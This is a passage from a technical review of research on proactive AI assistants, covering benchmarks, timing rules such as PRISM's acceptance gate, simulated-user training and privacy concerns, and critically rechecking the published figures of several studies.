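Training on real data gave higher accuracy than training on synthetic data, by about 12 points for LLaMA and 9 for Qwen. LLaMA's recall hardly changed, so nearly all of its gain came from interrupting less. Based on the published scores, the untrained LLaMA model would have spoken at 71% of the moments without a need, the model trained on synthetic data at 62%, and the model trained on real data at between 35% and 42%. The last figure is a range because that model's scores are not quite consistent with a test set in which half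 the moments involve a need. None of the ProactiveBench agents in the previous section showed this kind of improvement from training.

The trained model would be less precise in ordinary use, because needs made up half of the test but only a quarter of the recorded events. If needs were that infrequent and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 71% to between 41% and 46%. The true figure could be higher, because the quiet moments in the test were deliberately chosen to be difficult, and a normal day has many easy ones.

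The results for the "how" task are weaker than they look. Looking up information accounts for 35% of all the recorded AI use, so if the test has the same mix, an agent that always guessed this category would be right about 35% of the time. Models trained on synthetic data were only about that accurate, and models trained on real data did about seven percentage points better.

### Does burstiness explain the gap?

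The team's explanation is that real behaviour has patterns that synthetic data lack, and their main example is burstiness. People tend to use an AI assistant several times in quick succession and then not for hours. With $\mu$ for the average gap between uses and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the gaps, burstiness is

$$B=\frac{\sigma-\mu}{\sigma+\mu}.$$

If all gaps are equal, $\sigma$ is zero and $B$ is −1. If uses occur at random at a constant rate, $\sigma$ is about equal to $\mu$ and $B$ is near 0. In the human records, $B$ was 0.787, so the standard deviation was more than eight times the average gap. The team gave a language model the same candidate times and had it choose at each one whether to use an assistant. For its choices, $B$ was 0.166, and the standard deviation was 1.4 times the average gap.

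This could well matter for training, because if uses come in clusters, someone who has just used an assistant is more likely to use it again soon, and five minutes of history can show that recent use. But the synthetic timings in this comparison came from a different procedure than the 741 synthetic training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that burstiness contributed to the gap in accuracy. A direct test would be to train again on the real events with their timing scrambled.

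The real examples also had the advantage of coming from the same pool of volunteers as the test. A model trained on them can learn in which applications these students tend to turn to AI (mostly the browser). Even without training, overall accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.1% when the team added a summary of past behaviour to the models' instructions, including how often people had sought help in each application. So the result supports collecting data from the people an agent will serve, but it doesn't establish that records of some other group would beat good synthetic data.

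### Routines and unstated preferences

Repetition is another possible sign of what a person wants. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, looked for it in two months of Android records from 91 people, taken from the FingerTip dataset. They used the first 80% of each person's records as history and drew test cases from the rest. For each later action, they found the most similar earlier ones and measured how consistently these fell at the same hour and in the same setting. (The printed formula adds the measures of irregularity to the score, which would favour erratic habits, so the team presumably reversed their sign in practice.)

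Human annotators checked the candidates and kept 775 preferences and 215 routines. A preference is a detail that people leave out of an instruction because it's always the same, such as which shopping app to open. A routine is something a person does regularly enough that an agent could suggest it without any instruction. Signing in to an app was the most common routine, at 14.6%, while setting alarms, checking the weather and tracking workouts each made up about 9%.

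The team's memory system, HIM-Agent, groups similar records and stores a group as a routine if it recurs often under stable conditions. It then gives the language model the routine with its usual time and setting. To test this, the team added 100 quiet states to the 215 routines. The false-alarm rate here is the share of quiet states in which the agent made a proposal. For GPT-5.1, it was 62% with only recent records and 49% with HIM-Agent. Under ProactiveBench's definition, HIM-Agent's rate would be 22%, because most of its proposals came at moments with a routine.

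The improvement again doesn't show up in F1. HIM-Agent scored 79.7%, while an agent that spoke every time would score 81.1% on this test. HIM-Agent's accuracy was higher, at about 72% compared with 68%. Predicting when to speak was also easier than predicting what to suggest, since a language model judged that only 36.3% of HIM-Agent's suggestions matched what the person did.

### Statements about a person

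Routines can't help with something that happens once, such as a friend's wedding. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz (the researcher behind LookOut) and colleagues present a system that turns observations into plain-language statements about a person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. From a message on the screen, it might record that the user has been invited to a wedding (confidence 1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4). When new evidence arrives, the system retrieves related statements and rewrites them. Each statement also has a decay rate, so "is debugging a memory leak" fades faster than "is a PhD student".

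The team built an assistant on top of this, called Gumbo, which decides when to speak by Horvitz's rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the user finds a suggestion valuable, $B$ the benefit if so, $C_{FP}$ the cost of an unwanted suggestion and $C_{FN}$ the cost of withholding a wanted one. Gumbo speaks if

$$pB-(1-p)C_{FP}>-p\,C_{FN},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{C_{FP}}{B+C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

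With a benefit of 6 and costs of 4 and 2, the threshold is one third. If a deadline doubles the cost of an unwanted suggestion to 8, the threshold rises to one half. However, a language model estimates all four numbers, and nobody fitted them to users' responses. The system still made suggestions too often. The rule considers each suggestion separately, although a fifth in one minute is more annoying than the first. The team therefore added a limit of one suggestion per minute.

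Eighteen people tested the statements by letting the system read their last 200 emails. They judged 76% of the sampled statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The team calls the confidences well calibrated because their Brier score was 0.17. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. But a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would score 0.18. When five people later ran Gumbo for five days, 79% of the statements were correct and the Brier score was 0.28, compared with 0.17 for a constant 79%. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much, but the confidences still can't be used as probabilities without correction. Even a well-calibrated confidence that someone needs a suit wouldn't give the probability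 that they'd accept help finding one.

### Predicting the next action

One can also reward a model for predicting what the person does next, without using judgments of need. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues did this in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), using 1.9 million screenshots from 20 people's phones, taken over four weeks in 2021. A vision-language model turned the screenshots into descriptions of about 360,000 actions. The trained model, LongNAP, reads 16 actions, searches its notes on the person's past, and predicts the next eight actions.

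LongNAP is trained using GRPO, with four attempts at each prediction. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares each attempt with what the person did in the next few minutes and gives it a score from 0 to 1, which is used as the reward, so no annotator has to say yes or no. Models trained separately for each person averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini with examples from that person's history and 0.21 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, or mostly right, as did 26% of its most confident ones.

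A correct prediction may still be useless as a suggestion. In one of the paper's examples, someone snoozes an alarm three times, and a model might predict a fourth. The researchers acknowledge that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. They have nevertheless released SleepWalk, a demonstration in which an agent carries out LongNAP's predictions.

### What behaviour leaves out

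All of this work uses what people did as a proxy for what they would have wanted from an agent. The proxy can be wrong in either direction, because people may want help that their actions don't show, or may prefer to do a task themselves. One of Gumbo's users enjoyed planning trips, and was pleased that it offered a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a complete plan. Gumbo did this because it had recorded that preference. Travel searches alone would have suggested that the user needed a travel planner. Similarly, someone who opens ChatGPT to work through an idea may not have wanted an agent to start the conversation.

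The opposite error is probably more common. ProAgentBench counts a student who struggles with a formula for an hour without opening an AI assistant as needing nothing. Its method of choosing quiet moments makes this worse, because it picks moments that closely resemble requests for help, and these are the most likely to contain unstated needs. An agent that offered help at such a moment might be right, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. Training on these labels teaches an agent to anticipate requests, so it will serve frequent AI users better than people who wouldn't think of asking.

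Gumbo offers some evidence that people have unvoiced needs and that an agent can find them. One participant, who was looking into a new theoretical framework, received a LaTeX outline relating it to their own research. They hadn't asked for the outline, but it was how they liked to start on new ideas. Another got a moving schedule that accounted for a budget and a roommate. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Many others came too late, when the person had already started or finished the task. The study had five participants, all of whom knew the researchers or an acquaintance of theirs, so it shows that such help is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

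### What the records cost

ProAgentBench's volunteers gave informed consent, could withdraw, and could delete any screenshot without giving a reason. Before they reviewed the screenshots, however, Qwen3-VL-Plus screened all of them for private material. The paper lists it as a closed-source model, so an outside company's system had apparently already processed the images. FingerTip's participants signed a data agreement and were told not to upload anything private. Such precautions also distort the data, because an agent trained on cleaned records has seen few examples involving banking, illness or private messages, where an unwanted suggestion would intrude most.

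It is harder to get consent from the other people whose information appears on the screen. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, one participant was surprised to see statements naming friends who had only written an email. A module meant to filter out private information let through 7 of the 180 statements that participants reviewed. The module infers what a person considers private from what they have shared before. One Gumbo user had discussed sensitive topics with others, and the module wrongly inferred that it could store those topics. Another person's model treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests.

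A user can accept a suggestion and still be uncomfortable with how the agent came up with it. The participant who received the LaTeX outline was impressed and wanted to keep Gumbo after the study, but also described its understanding of their work as "actually kind of scary". A reward model would be trained only on the first reaction. Another participant said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting the researcher. People who refuse for that reason produce no labels, so acceptance data come from those who mind least.

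### What Google does with activity data

Commercial assistants now collect similar data on a much larger scale. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* describes Daily Brief, an opt-in feature that gathers updates from Gmail and Calendar in the background and suggests next steps. Users steer it with a thumbs up or down.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists information from connected apps, screen content, interaction logs and feedback among the data Google collects, for purposes that include improving generative AI models. Dismissed suggestions aren't on the list, though "interaction logs" is broad enough to cover them. Human reviewers read some chats, which Google keeps for up to three years. When the "Keep activity" setting is off, Google doesn't use future chats to improve its models unless the user submits feedback. If they do, Google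 also collects up to 24 hours of chats, including any content from connected apps. If a thumbs down on a Daily Brief counts as feedback, rejecting a suggestion that way could give Google those chats too.

Other Google features keep more on the device. For personal suggestions on Pixel phones, Google encrypts the stored information and may use federated learning, in which phones help train a shared model without sending in their raw data. Android Authority's *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* describes a then-unreleased feature that reads the screen, notifications and chosen apps. According to the feature's in-app description, processing would stay on the phone and Google wouldn't use the data for training or human review. An agent built that way could still learn from dismissals on the phone, but Google would need something like federated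 learning to train an acceptance reward model on dismissals from many users.

In November 2026, Google announced that Gemini users will be able to opt out of AI training while keeping their chat history (McNeal, 2026, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*). If users turn history off, Google will store their chats for around two months, up from the 72 hours in its October notice.

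## PRISM: separating whether help is needed from whether it is accepted

ProAgentBench infers a need when someone opens an AI assistant, and ProactiveBench infers one when someone accepts a proposal. PRISM, which Fu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, estimates need and acceptance as separate probabilities, then uses a rule that combines them to decide whether the agent speaks.

### Saying yes to help one did not need

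Suppose the user has read John's email and is already opening the calendar when an agent offers to book the meeting. The user will probably accept, because that is a little quicker than refusing and booking it by hand. The offer saves a few seconds at most, but an acceptance log would record it as a success.

People who write with AI suggestions behave similarly. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants readily accepted text that only roughly matched their views, possibly because accepting was easiest. One said the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Many also treated suggestions as templates they could edit later, which made them even more willing to accept them.

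Asking people when they want help is also unreliable. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) presented people with descriptions of varied writing situations. Whether they wanted an AI draft depended on the effort of composing the text and very little on urgency, yet they ranked urgency as the most important factor. Systems built on these stated preferences did worse than systems that ignored them.

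People also refuse help when the need is real. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios around needs such as a missing prerequisite for a trip, and 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and in 61% of those rejections the agent had acted too early or gone too far. Tang and colleagues accordingly treat the user's need and interruptibility as two separate hidden quantities. Whether the user accepts depends on both, and on the proposal itself.

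### Deriving the gate

Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a refused proposal (a false alarm) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of withholding help that the user needed and would have accepted. Speaking costs something only if the user refuses, so its expected cost is $C_{FA}(1-p_{\text{accept}})$. The expected cost of silence is $C_{FN}\,p_{\text{need}}\,p_{\text{accept}}$. The agent should speak when that is at least as large:

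$$C_{FA}(1-p_{\text{accept}})\le C_{FN}\,p_{\text{need}}\,p_{\text{accept}}.$$

Moving both terms with $p_{\text{accept}}$ to the same side gives $C_{FA}\le p_{\text{accept}}(C_{FA}+p_{\text{need}}C_{FN})$, and therefore

$$p_{\text{accept}}\ \ge\ \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. It falls as the need becomes more certain.

| Probability of need | Threshold with equal costs | Threshold if missed help costs three times as much |
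|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

This is stricter than the reward that Lu and colleagues defined for ProactiveBench. If there is a 60% chance that the user needs help and a 50% chance that they would accept the agent's proposal, speaking has an expected value of 0.5 under that reward, against 0.4 for silence. PRISM with equal costs would require a 62.5% chance of acceptance before the agent spoke. They differ because the older reward penalises silence whenever the user needed anything, while PRISM penalises it only if the user would have welcomed that proposal.

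A developer can change the two costs without retraining the agent, to make it offer help more or less readily. The costs stay fixed during use, though Fu and colleagues acknowledge that missing a need is worse near a deadline and that a false alarm is less harmful when the user is visibly stuck.

### What the derivation assumes

Multiplying $p_{\text{need}}$ by $p_{\text{accept}}$ is correct only if need and acceptance are independent given what the agent has observed, and usually they won't be. Suppose a user needs help 20% of the time, and accepts 90% of proposals when in need and 30% otherwise. The overall chance of acceptance is 42%. The chance that the user both needs help and would accept it is 18%, but the product used in the rule is only 8.4%. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for missed help, the rule requires a 56% chance of acceptance, so the agent stays silent. The true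 expected penalty is 0.58 for speaking and 0.72 for silence, so the agent should have spoken.

The derivation also assigns no penalty to an accepted proposal, even if the user didn't need it. If false alarms and missed needs carry equal penalties, the agent speaks when there is a 20% chance of need and a 90% chance of acceptance, although the help is probably unnecessary. Penalizing each unneeded acceptance just over a tenth as much as a false alarm would make silence the better choice. PRISM's rule gives less weight to likely acceptance when need is doubtful, but a user who is likely enough to accept will still get many unneeded offers.

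Fu and colleagues' test is stricter than their rule on this point. Its judges are supposed to count a proposal as right only if the user needed help and would have accepted it, so a proposal that the user would accept but didn't need counts as a false alarm. If false alarms and missed chances to help were equally bad, and need and acceptance were independent, an agent tuned to this test would speak only when $p_{\text{need}}\times p_{\text{accept}}$ was at least 50%. It would therefore stay silent when the chance of need was 20%, even if the user was certain to accept.

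### Choosing examples and fine-tuning

PRISM's training starts with a teacher, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which runs the whole procedure on ProactiveBench's training traces and produces a proposal and both probabilities. Fu and colleagues rank the results with a score, keep the best, and fine-tune a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, on them. The score is

$$R_{DC}=y_{\text{accept}}-(q_{\text{need}}-y_{\text{need}})^2-\mathbf{1}\{\text{need predicted}\}\,(q_{\text{accept}}-y_{\text{accept}})^2.$$

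Each $y$ is the correct label, 1 or 0, and each $q$ is the teacher's probability. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the teacher predicted a need and 0 otherwise. The score rewards acceptance and subtracts squared errors in the probabilities. If the teacher gives 90% for need and 80% for acceptance, and both labels are 1, the example scores 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95. With the same probabilities, if the user needed help but refused the proposal, the example scores −0.65.

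This ranking may place correct silences too low. If $y_{\text{accept}}$ is 0 when there is no proposal, a correct silence scores at most 0, while an accepted proposal with both probabilities at an uninformative 50% scores 0.5. Keeping the top-ranked examples would then fill the training set with accepted proposals. The problem would not arise under ProactiveBench's convention, which counts an approved silence as an acceptance.

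The selected set has 1,800 examples, less than a third of the original data. Fine-tuning made three passes over it and took about two and a half hours on one A100 processor. The training objective has terms for need, acceptance and burden. The burden term penalises false alarms and unnecessary slow reasoning. The acceptance term uses inverse propensity scoring, because users can accept or refuse only what an agent proposes. If the agent makes a suggestion in only one of every five similar situations, each user response counts five times, to make up for the four situations without one.

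### Thinking longer near the threshold

The student first makes a fast estimate of the probability that the user will accept help. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, the student runs one slower reasoning pass with counterfactual checks before deciding. When unwanted help and missed help are treated as equally bad and the chance of need is 20%, this applies to estimates between 73% and 93%. About 11% of cases went to the slow pass.

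| Strategy | Precision | F1 | Average tokens | Latency (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 71.08% | 83.09% | 510 | 176 ms |
| Always slow | 75.17% | 86.79% | 693 | 312 ms |
| Slow near the threshold | 78.81% | 88.15% | 541 | 196 ms |

Saving the slow pass for borderline cases is sensible, because a small change in the estimate can change the decision there. The size of the benefit is harder to believe. Accuracy rose by eight points although only 11% of cases got the slow pass, so it must have corrected about three quarters of them without introducing new errors. Slow reasoning on every case also did worse than slow reasoning on a few, which is strange. The best F1 here, 88.15%, is higher than the 86.61% in the paper's main results, even though both are supposed to describe the full method.

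### How well calibrated are the estimates?

Fu and colleagues calibrate both probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each estimate by a constant fitted on separate data. The constants were 0.5 for need and 0.7 for acceptance. Constants below 1 move estimates away from 50%, so the student's original estimates had been too close to 50%. After scaling, a 60% chance of need becomes 69%, and a 60% chance of acceptance becomes 64%.

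Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. It fell from 21.5% to 12.2% for need and from 13.2% to 7.4% for acceptance. An average gap of seven points is usable for a rough gate, though predictions in a particular range, such as those near 70%, may still be quite far off.

Well-calibrated estimates may still fail to distinguish good proposals from bad ones. The Brier score for acceptance, introduced earlier with Gumbo, improved only from 0.186 to 0.182. The judges in the same experiment accepted about 75% of proposals, and always predicting 75% would score 0.188 if the Brier score covers similar cases. By that measure, the student's estimates were only slightly better than predicting the average acceptance rate for every proposal. However, in a stress test with a deliberately pessimistic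 setting, precision reached 88.7%, though recall was only 37.5%, so the estimates do seem to contain some information about which proposals are safest.

### Results from a different judge

On ProactiveBench's 233 test events, Fu and colleagues report an F1 of 86.61% and a false-alarm rate of 22.94% for PRISM. With people as judges, the figures are 84.85% and 25.91%. The paper's abstract puts the improvement over strong baselines at 20.14 points of F1, which is the distance from the 66.47% of the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B agent. (It also gives a reduction in false alarms of 22.78%, where the results table implies 27.28 points, so two digits may have changed places.)

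This comparison uses different judges for PRISM and the five older systems. The older systems' scores match, to the second decimal, those published by Lu and colleagues, who used their trained reward model as the judge. PRISM's scores come from a majority vote of three language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If this panel is more lenient than the reward model, PRISM would score higher even if the agent were no better.

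The choice of judge could make a large difference. Liu and colleagues measured a precision of about 15% for untrained Qwen3-8B with the original reward model, while Fu and colleagues report 73% for the same model with their panel. The judge may not explain the whole gap, because recall also differed (99% in the first test and 74% in the second). This suggests that the model had different instructions and spoke more often in the first test.

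To validate the panel, Fu and colleagues had seven volunteers, including students of programming, marketing and business, label 229 events. The panel agreed with the volunteers' majority vote on 89.1% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 62% agreement, as it would if the panel and the volunteers each said yes about three quarters of the time. In that case, a judge that always said yes would agree with the volunteers on about 75% of events, so the panel's 89.1% is a real improvement but less impressive than it first appears. The "human experts" in the main results appear to be these same volunteers, since the appendix reports the identical F1 for their majority vote.

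GPT-4o's place on the judging panel is a concern because it accepted all 30 unneeded proposals in the earlier reward-model test, although it now needs a second judge to agree before its vote prevails. DeepSeek-R1 was both PRISM's teacher and one of its judges, but that doesn't seem to explain PRISM's lead over it. PRISM scored 86.05% and DeepSeek-R1 82.92% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced DeepSeek-R1 on the panel, and they scored 84.85% and 82.05% when volunteers judged them. An improvement of about three points over DeepSeek-R1 is therefore much better supported than one of 20 points over the older agents.

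### Better proposals or more silence?

Although PRISM's stated purpose is to make agents hold back, its headline percentages fit an agent that almost never did. The counts below are inferred from the published figures, and those for untrained Qwen3-8B are approximate because its percentages don't correspond exactly to whole-number counts.

| Agent and judge | Accepted proposals | Refused proposals | Correct silences | Missed needs | F1 |
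|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained (panel) | about 104 | about 38 | about 54 | about 37 | 73.34% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (panel) | 157 | 60 | 13 | 3 | 83.28% |
| PRISM (panel) | 178 | 53 | 0 | 2 | 86.61% |
| PRISM (people, 229 events) | 168 | 59 | 1 | 1 | 84.85% |

On this reading, PRISM made a proposal at 231 of 233 events and was wrong to make none at the other two. Training made Qwen3-8B propose help far more often, and refused proposals rose from about 38 to 53. The false-alarm rate still fell because accepted proposals rose faster. If PRISM had also made proposals at the other two events and the user had refused both, its F1 would have been the same. The gain over the teacher thus appears to come from better proposals, with almost no contribution from the gate.

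PRISM's lead over the teacher is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. By these counts, the teacher was right at 170 events and PRISM at 178. The published 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is 1.10 to 5.76 points, about what would result if PRISM was right wherever the teacher was and at eight more events. But the teacher was correctly silent 13 times, and PRISM never was. If the user needed nothing at those 13 events, PRISM was wrong there and must have been right at 21 or more events where the teacher was wrong. With at least 34 such disagreements, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 8.3 points, which includes zero.

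Results with the original judge also suggest that what an assistant proposes matters more than when it does so. Liu and colleagues let each of their 14 language models speak at every event, while their small network still chose the relevant files and pages. Letting the network also decide when to speak added only 3.2 points of F1 on average, out of the total gain of 16.7.

Some results in PRISM's appendices conflict with an agent that nearly always speaks. Fu and colleagues varied the penalties for missed help and false alarms. The scores imply that the agent stayed silent at about a third of events when the two penalties were equal, and also when the penalty for missed help was four times as large. When it was twice as large, the scores imply almost no silence. This is odd, because the agent should speak most when the penalty for missing a need is highest. In the stress test, an optimistic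 setting changed 68% of decisions, which is impossible if the agent was already speaking at 99% of events and the setting only made it speak more. Either the appendix experiments used a noticeably different agent or some of the numbers are wrong.

### A threshold printed upside down

There is also some doubt about which rule the agent followed. The appendix derives the threshold correctly, then restates it in terms of odds with the right-hand side inverted. A later appendix gives the default threshold in the code as

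$$\frac{p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}{C_{FA}+p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}},$$

and a footnote there states that all reported results use this version. With equal costs, it requires only a 17% chance of acceptance when the chance of need is 20%, and no chance at all when the user certainly needs nothing. An agent built this way would speak most freely when it had least reason to. The name of the software setting refers to a summary measure of benefit against burden, so the footnote may apply only to that measure. The poster that Fu and colleagues showed at ICLR has the correct rule.

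Their experiments don't settle the question. Without the slow pass, recall fell from 100% to 86% as false alarms became more expensive relative to missed needs, which is what the correct rule predicts. A test on the untrained model points the other way. There, a threshold based only on the costs gave a recall of 38.5%, and one that also used $p_{\text{need}}$ gave 72.4%. Under the correct rule, including a probability of need below 1 can only raise the threshold, so the second version should have caught no more needs than the first. The inverted rule predicts the order they found. (This assumes that the cost-only version is the same formula with $p_{\text{need}}$ set to 1.)

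### Does acceptance alone fail?

The paper's most direct evidence for separating need from acceptance comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. Fu and colleagues set $p_{\text{need}}$ to 1, so the gate depended only on predicted acceptance and the costs. They report that the false-alarm rate rose to 62.5%, compared with 22.94% for the full gate and 29.1% for a gate based on need alone. They attribute the increase to users often accepting suggestions that are helpful but badly timed.

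The direction is plausible, since assuming a need lowers the threshold and lets more proposals through. But the printed figure of 62.5% can't be right, because it and the 46.2% precision in the same row should add up to 100%, and they add up to 108.7%. The row's recall of 99.95% is also impossible in a single run on 233 events, since one miss would lower recall to 99.57% or less.

A larger problem is that the full gate had already let through 231 proposals, so under the correct rule, removing $p_{\text{need}}$ could add at most two more. If the user refused both, the false-alarm rate would rise from 22.9% to 23.6%. Even the always-fast strategy, whose scores imply a proposal at every event, had a rate of only 28.9%. The case for treating need as a separate quantity is sound in theory, but this experiment can't show how much it helps.

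The comparison of training methods has a similar flaw. Fu and colleagues report an F1 of 76.09% for plain fine-tuning on the unfiltered data, ten points below PRISM, but the precision of 72.43% and recall of 100% they report give an F1 of 84.0%. They probably used the recall for another method, dynamic fine-tuning, by mistake, since that recall of 80.14% gives 76.09% with the same precision. With the corrected figure, choosing examples by $R_{DC}$ improved F1 by about 2.6 points.

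### When correct silence counts

In the evaluation by Pei and colleagues, annotators could accept an agent's decision to do nothing, and the main score is the share of all responses they accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.75%, with 44.75 points from accepted interventions and 25 from accepted decisions to do nothing. Grok 4.7 scored 65.25%. It earned more points from interventions (62.5), but it almost always intervened, so it earned few for doing nothing. Under F1, the metric ProactiveBench uses, Grok would lead with about 78% to Claude's 75%.

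## ProPerSim and the 1,000 personas: training on simulated users

A developer can have a simulated user rate both a suggestion and silence for the same moment, which a deployed agent can't do with a real person. A simulated user also costs less than a panel of annotators and can keep answering for weeks. But everything the agent learns about people then comes from a language model's simulation of them.

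Lu and colleagues generated events with a simulated user, but human annotators labeled the data for their reward model. In *ProPerSim*, Jiho Kim and colleagues used simulation in place of the annotators too.

### A rating every two and a half minutes

ProPerSim takes place in a house adapted from Smallville, a virtual town that other researchers built for characters run by language models. Each of the 32 personas has a different combination of high and low settings for the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism). GPT-4o adds details such as age, job and interests, and plans each persona's day in activities of 10 to 30 minutes. One persona is a 29-year-old interior designer who hosts themed dinners and writes in a journal before bed.

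Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant sees what the person is doing, a summary of the day, and the five most similar past moments. It then makes a suggestion or stays silent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a low-cost Google model, rates the decision as that person would, giving 0 or 1 on each of four criteria, for a total of 0 to 4. The team first tried a finer scale, which might have captured degrees of annoyance, but the model's ratings on it were inconsistent.

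A language model drafted the criteria and the team cut the list to ten. Then 353 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, said which ones they considered necessary. Kim and colleagues dropped the two that fewer than half chose, diversity and interruption. The interruption criterion was that suggestions shouldn't needlessly break the user's concentration. Without it, interruptions count only through timing and frequency.

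The assistant (Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta) produces two candidate responses, one of which may be silence. The judge scores both, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair. At the end of each simulated day, the assistant trains on 200 examples drawn at random from all collected so far. Each persona gets its own assistant, and one run takes about ten days on an A100 processor.

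### What silence earns

| Criterion | A suggestion earns the point if | Silence earns the point if |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | it fits the person's tastes and current activity | the person missed nothing they would have liked |
| Frequency | the person still wants suggestions at this rate | the person has not gone too long without one |
| Timing | it comes at a time the person prefers | the person is busy or would rather be left alone |
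| Communication and safety | its tone and content respect the person's wishes | saying nothing was appropriate |

The personal preference criterion favors suggestions over silence. Each persona's rubric lists the kinds of suggestion that person likes, but has no way to record that they would rather receive none. The judge is also told that silence may be a missed opportunity. After training, suggestions earned the personal preference point 83% of the time, up from 77%, while silence earned it about 61% of the time. An assistant trained on this criterion alone would learn to make suggestions at every opportunity.

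The frequency criterion pulls the other way. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a suggestion earns the frequency point and $f_0$ the chance that silence does. If the other two criteria make no difference, a suggestion has the higher expected score only when

$$0.83+f_1>0.61+f_0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad f_0-f_1<0.22.$$

The judge is instructed to give 0 to any suggestion that takes the rate above what the person wants, however useful it is. For someone who has already had enough suggestions, $f_1$ is close to zero and silence easily scores higher. If suggestions have been too rare, silence loses the point, which discourages the assistant from going quiet altogether.

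### From 24 suggestions an hour to six

At first the assistant made about 24 suggestions an hour, the maximum possible when it decides every 2.5 minutes whether to make one. After 14 simulated days it made about six an hour. Its mean score rose from about 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. The share of suggestions scoring at least 3, which the team calls successful interventions, rose from 51.06% to 71.51%. Showing an untrained assistant its past scores helped much less.

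The suggestions also became more specific. On the first day, the assistant suggested a cup of herbal tea to an IT technician dealing with a client's urgent problem. On the ninth day, it suggested that the technician note the key details of a connectivity fault. The later suggestion is more relevant, though a working technician might find it patronising.

Six suggestions an hour is still a lot. Of the six rubrics printed in the paper, none allows more than about one an hour, and four set the limit at five or fewer a day. The excess barely lowers the average score, because most of the 24 decisions in an hour are now decisions to stay silent. If a person wants one suggestion an hour and gets six, at most five decisions lose the frequency point, which lowers the average by about 0.2 points out of 4. The excess may not lower the success rate at all, since a suggestion that fails only on frequency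 still scores 3.

If the assistant went from speaking at almost every decision to speaking at a quarter of them, its average personal-preference score should have fallen from about 0.77 to 0.67. Kim and colleagues instead describe a modest improvement, so the averages may cover different sets of decisions.

Results varied widely between personas. The highest-scoring persona, at about 3.8, wanted philosophical questions and writing prompts two or three times a day. The lowest, which stayed near 2.5, wanted data and contrarian arguments between 6 and 9 a.m. and something more reflective after 9 p.m. An assistant could respect that timing preference for the twelve hours in between by saying nothing, so it is surprising that two weeks of training achieved so little. This may be partly because silence scored low on personal preference.

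### One model for a thousand personas

ProPerSim trains a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter model for each person, which is far beyond what a phone can do. Xuan and colleagues instead use 1,000 simulated users to train one small model on what people have in common, then adjust it to each user on the device.

Their personas come from an Nvidia dataset that matches US census statistics. GPT-4.1 writes a week of activities for each one, and an assistant makes proposals when help might be useful. The simulated user judges whether each proposal is appropriate, explains why, and gives the message it would have preferred. The team sorts these reactions into five categories: scheduling, priorities among kinds of task, autonomy (how much the assistant may do without asking), communication style, and adaptation to context. They train Llama-3.2-3B on about 100,000 such examples to recognise which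 categories matter at a given moment and to write a suitable message.

In one example, a man in Arizona is going through his morning routine at 6:30. He wants no distractions, and urgent reminders should wait until he is out of the shower. The message he supposedly prefers tells him that he is moving smoothly through his routine and that his son's soccer practice is now at 5 p.m. This isn't urgent so early in the morning, and he had asked for no unnecessary chatter. An example like this teaches a model to phrase an interruption nicely rather than hold it back.

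The second stage leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Suppose a user rejects a long message and comments that it should have been brief. The phone compares the model's activations for the comment with those for the rejected message. For each category $k$, the difference between the two averages gives a direction $v_k$, which the system adds to the activations $h$ when the model writes its next message:

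$$h'=h+\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

The strength $\alpha_k$ grows with repeated complaints and fades without them. An ignored proposal counts as a complaint, although Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the user may only have been distracted. In their demonstration, Lu and colleagues treat ignoring a proposal as a sign that the user is busy.

### What the timing score measures

The timing score is the share of moments when the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matches what the simulated user finds acceptable. It was 0.140 for the untrained model, 0.393 after ordinary fine-tuning on messages, and 0.817 after training with the five categories. A quality score, based on five ratings of each delivered message, rose from 0.797 to 0.915. Adjusting the model to individual users raised the timing score to 0.875, but the gain over the unadjusted model was not statistically significant for kinds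 of activity not in the training data.

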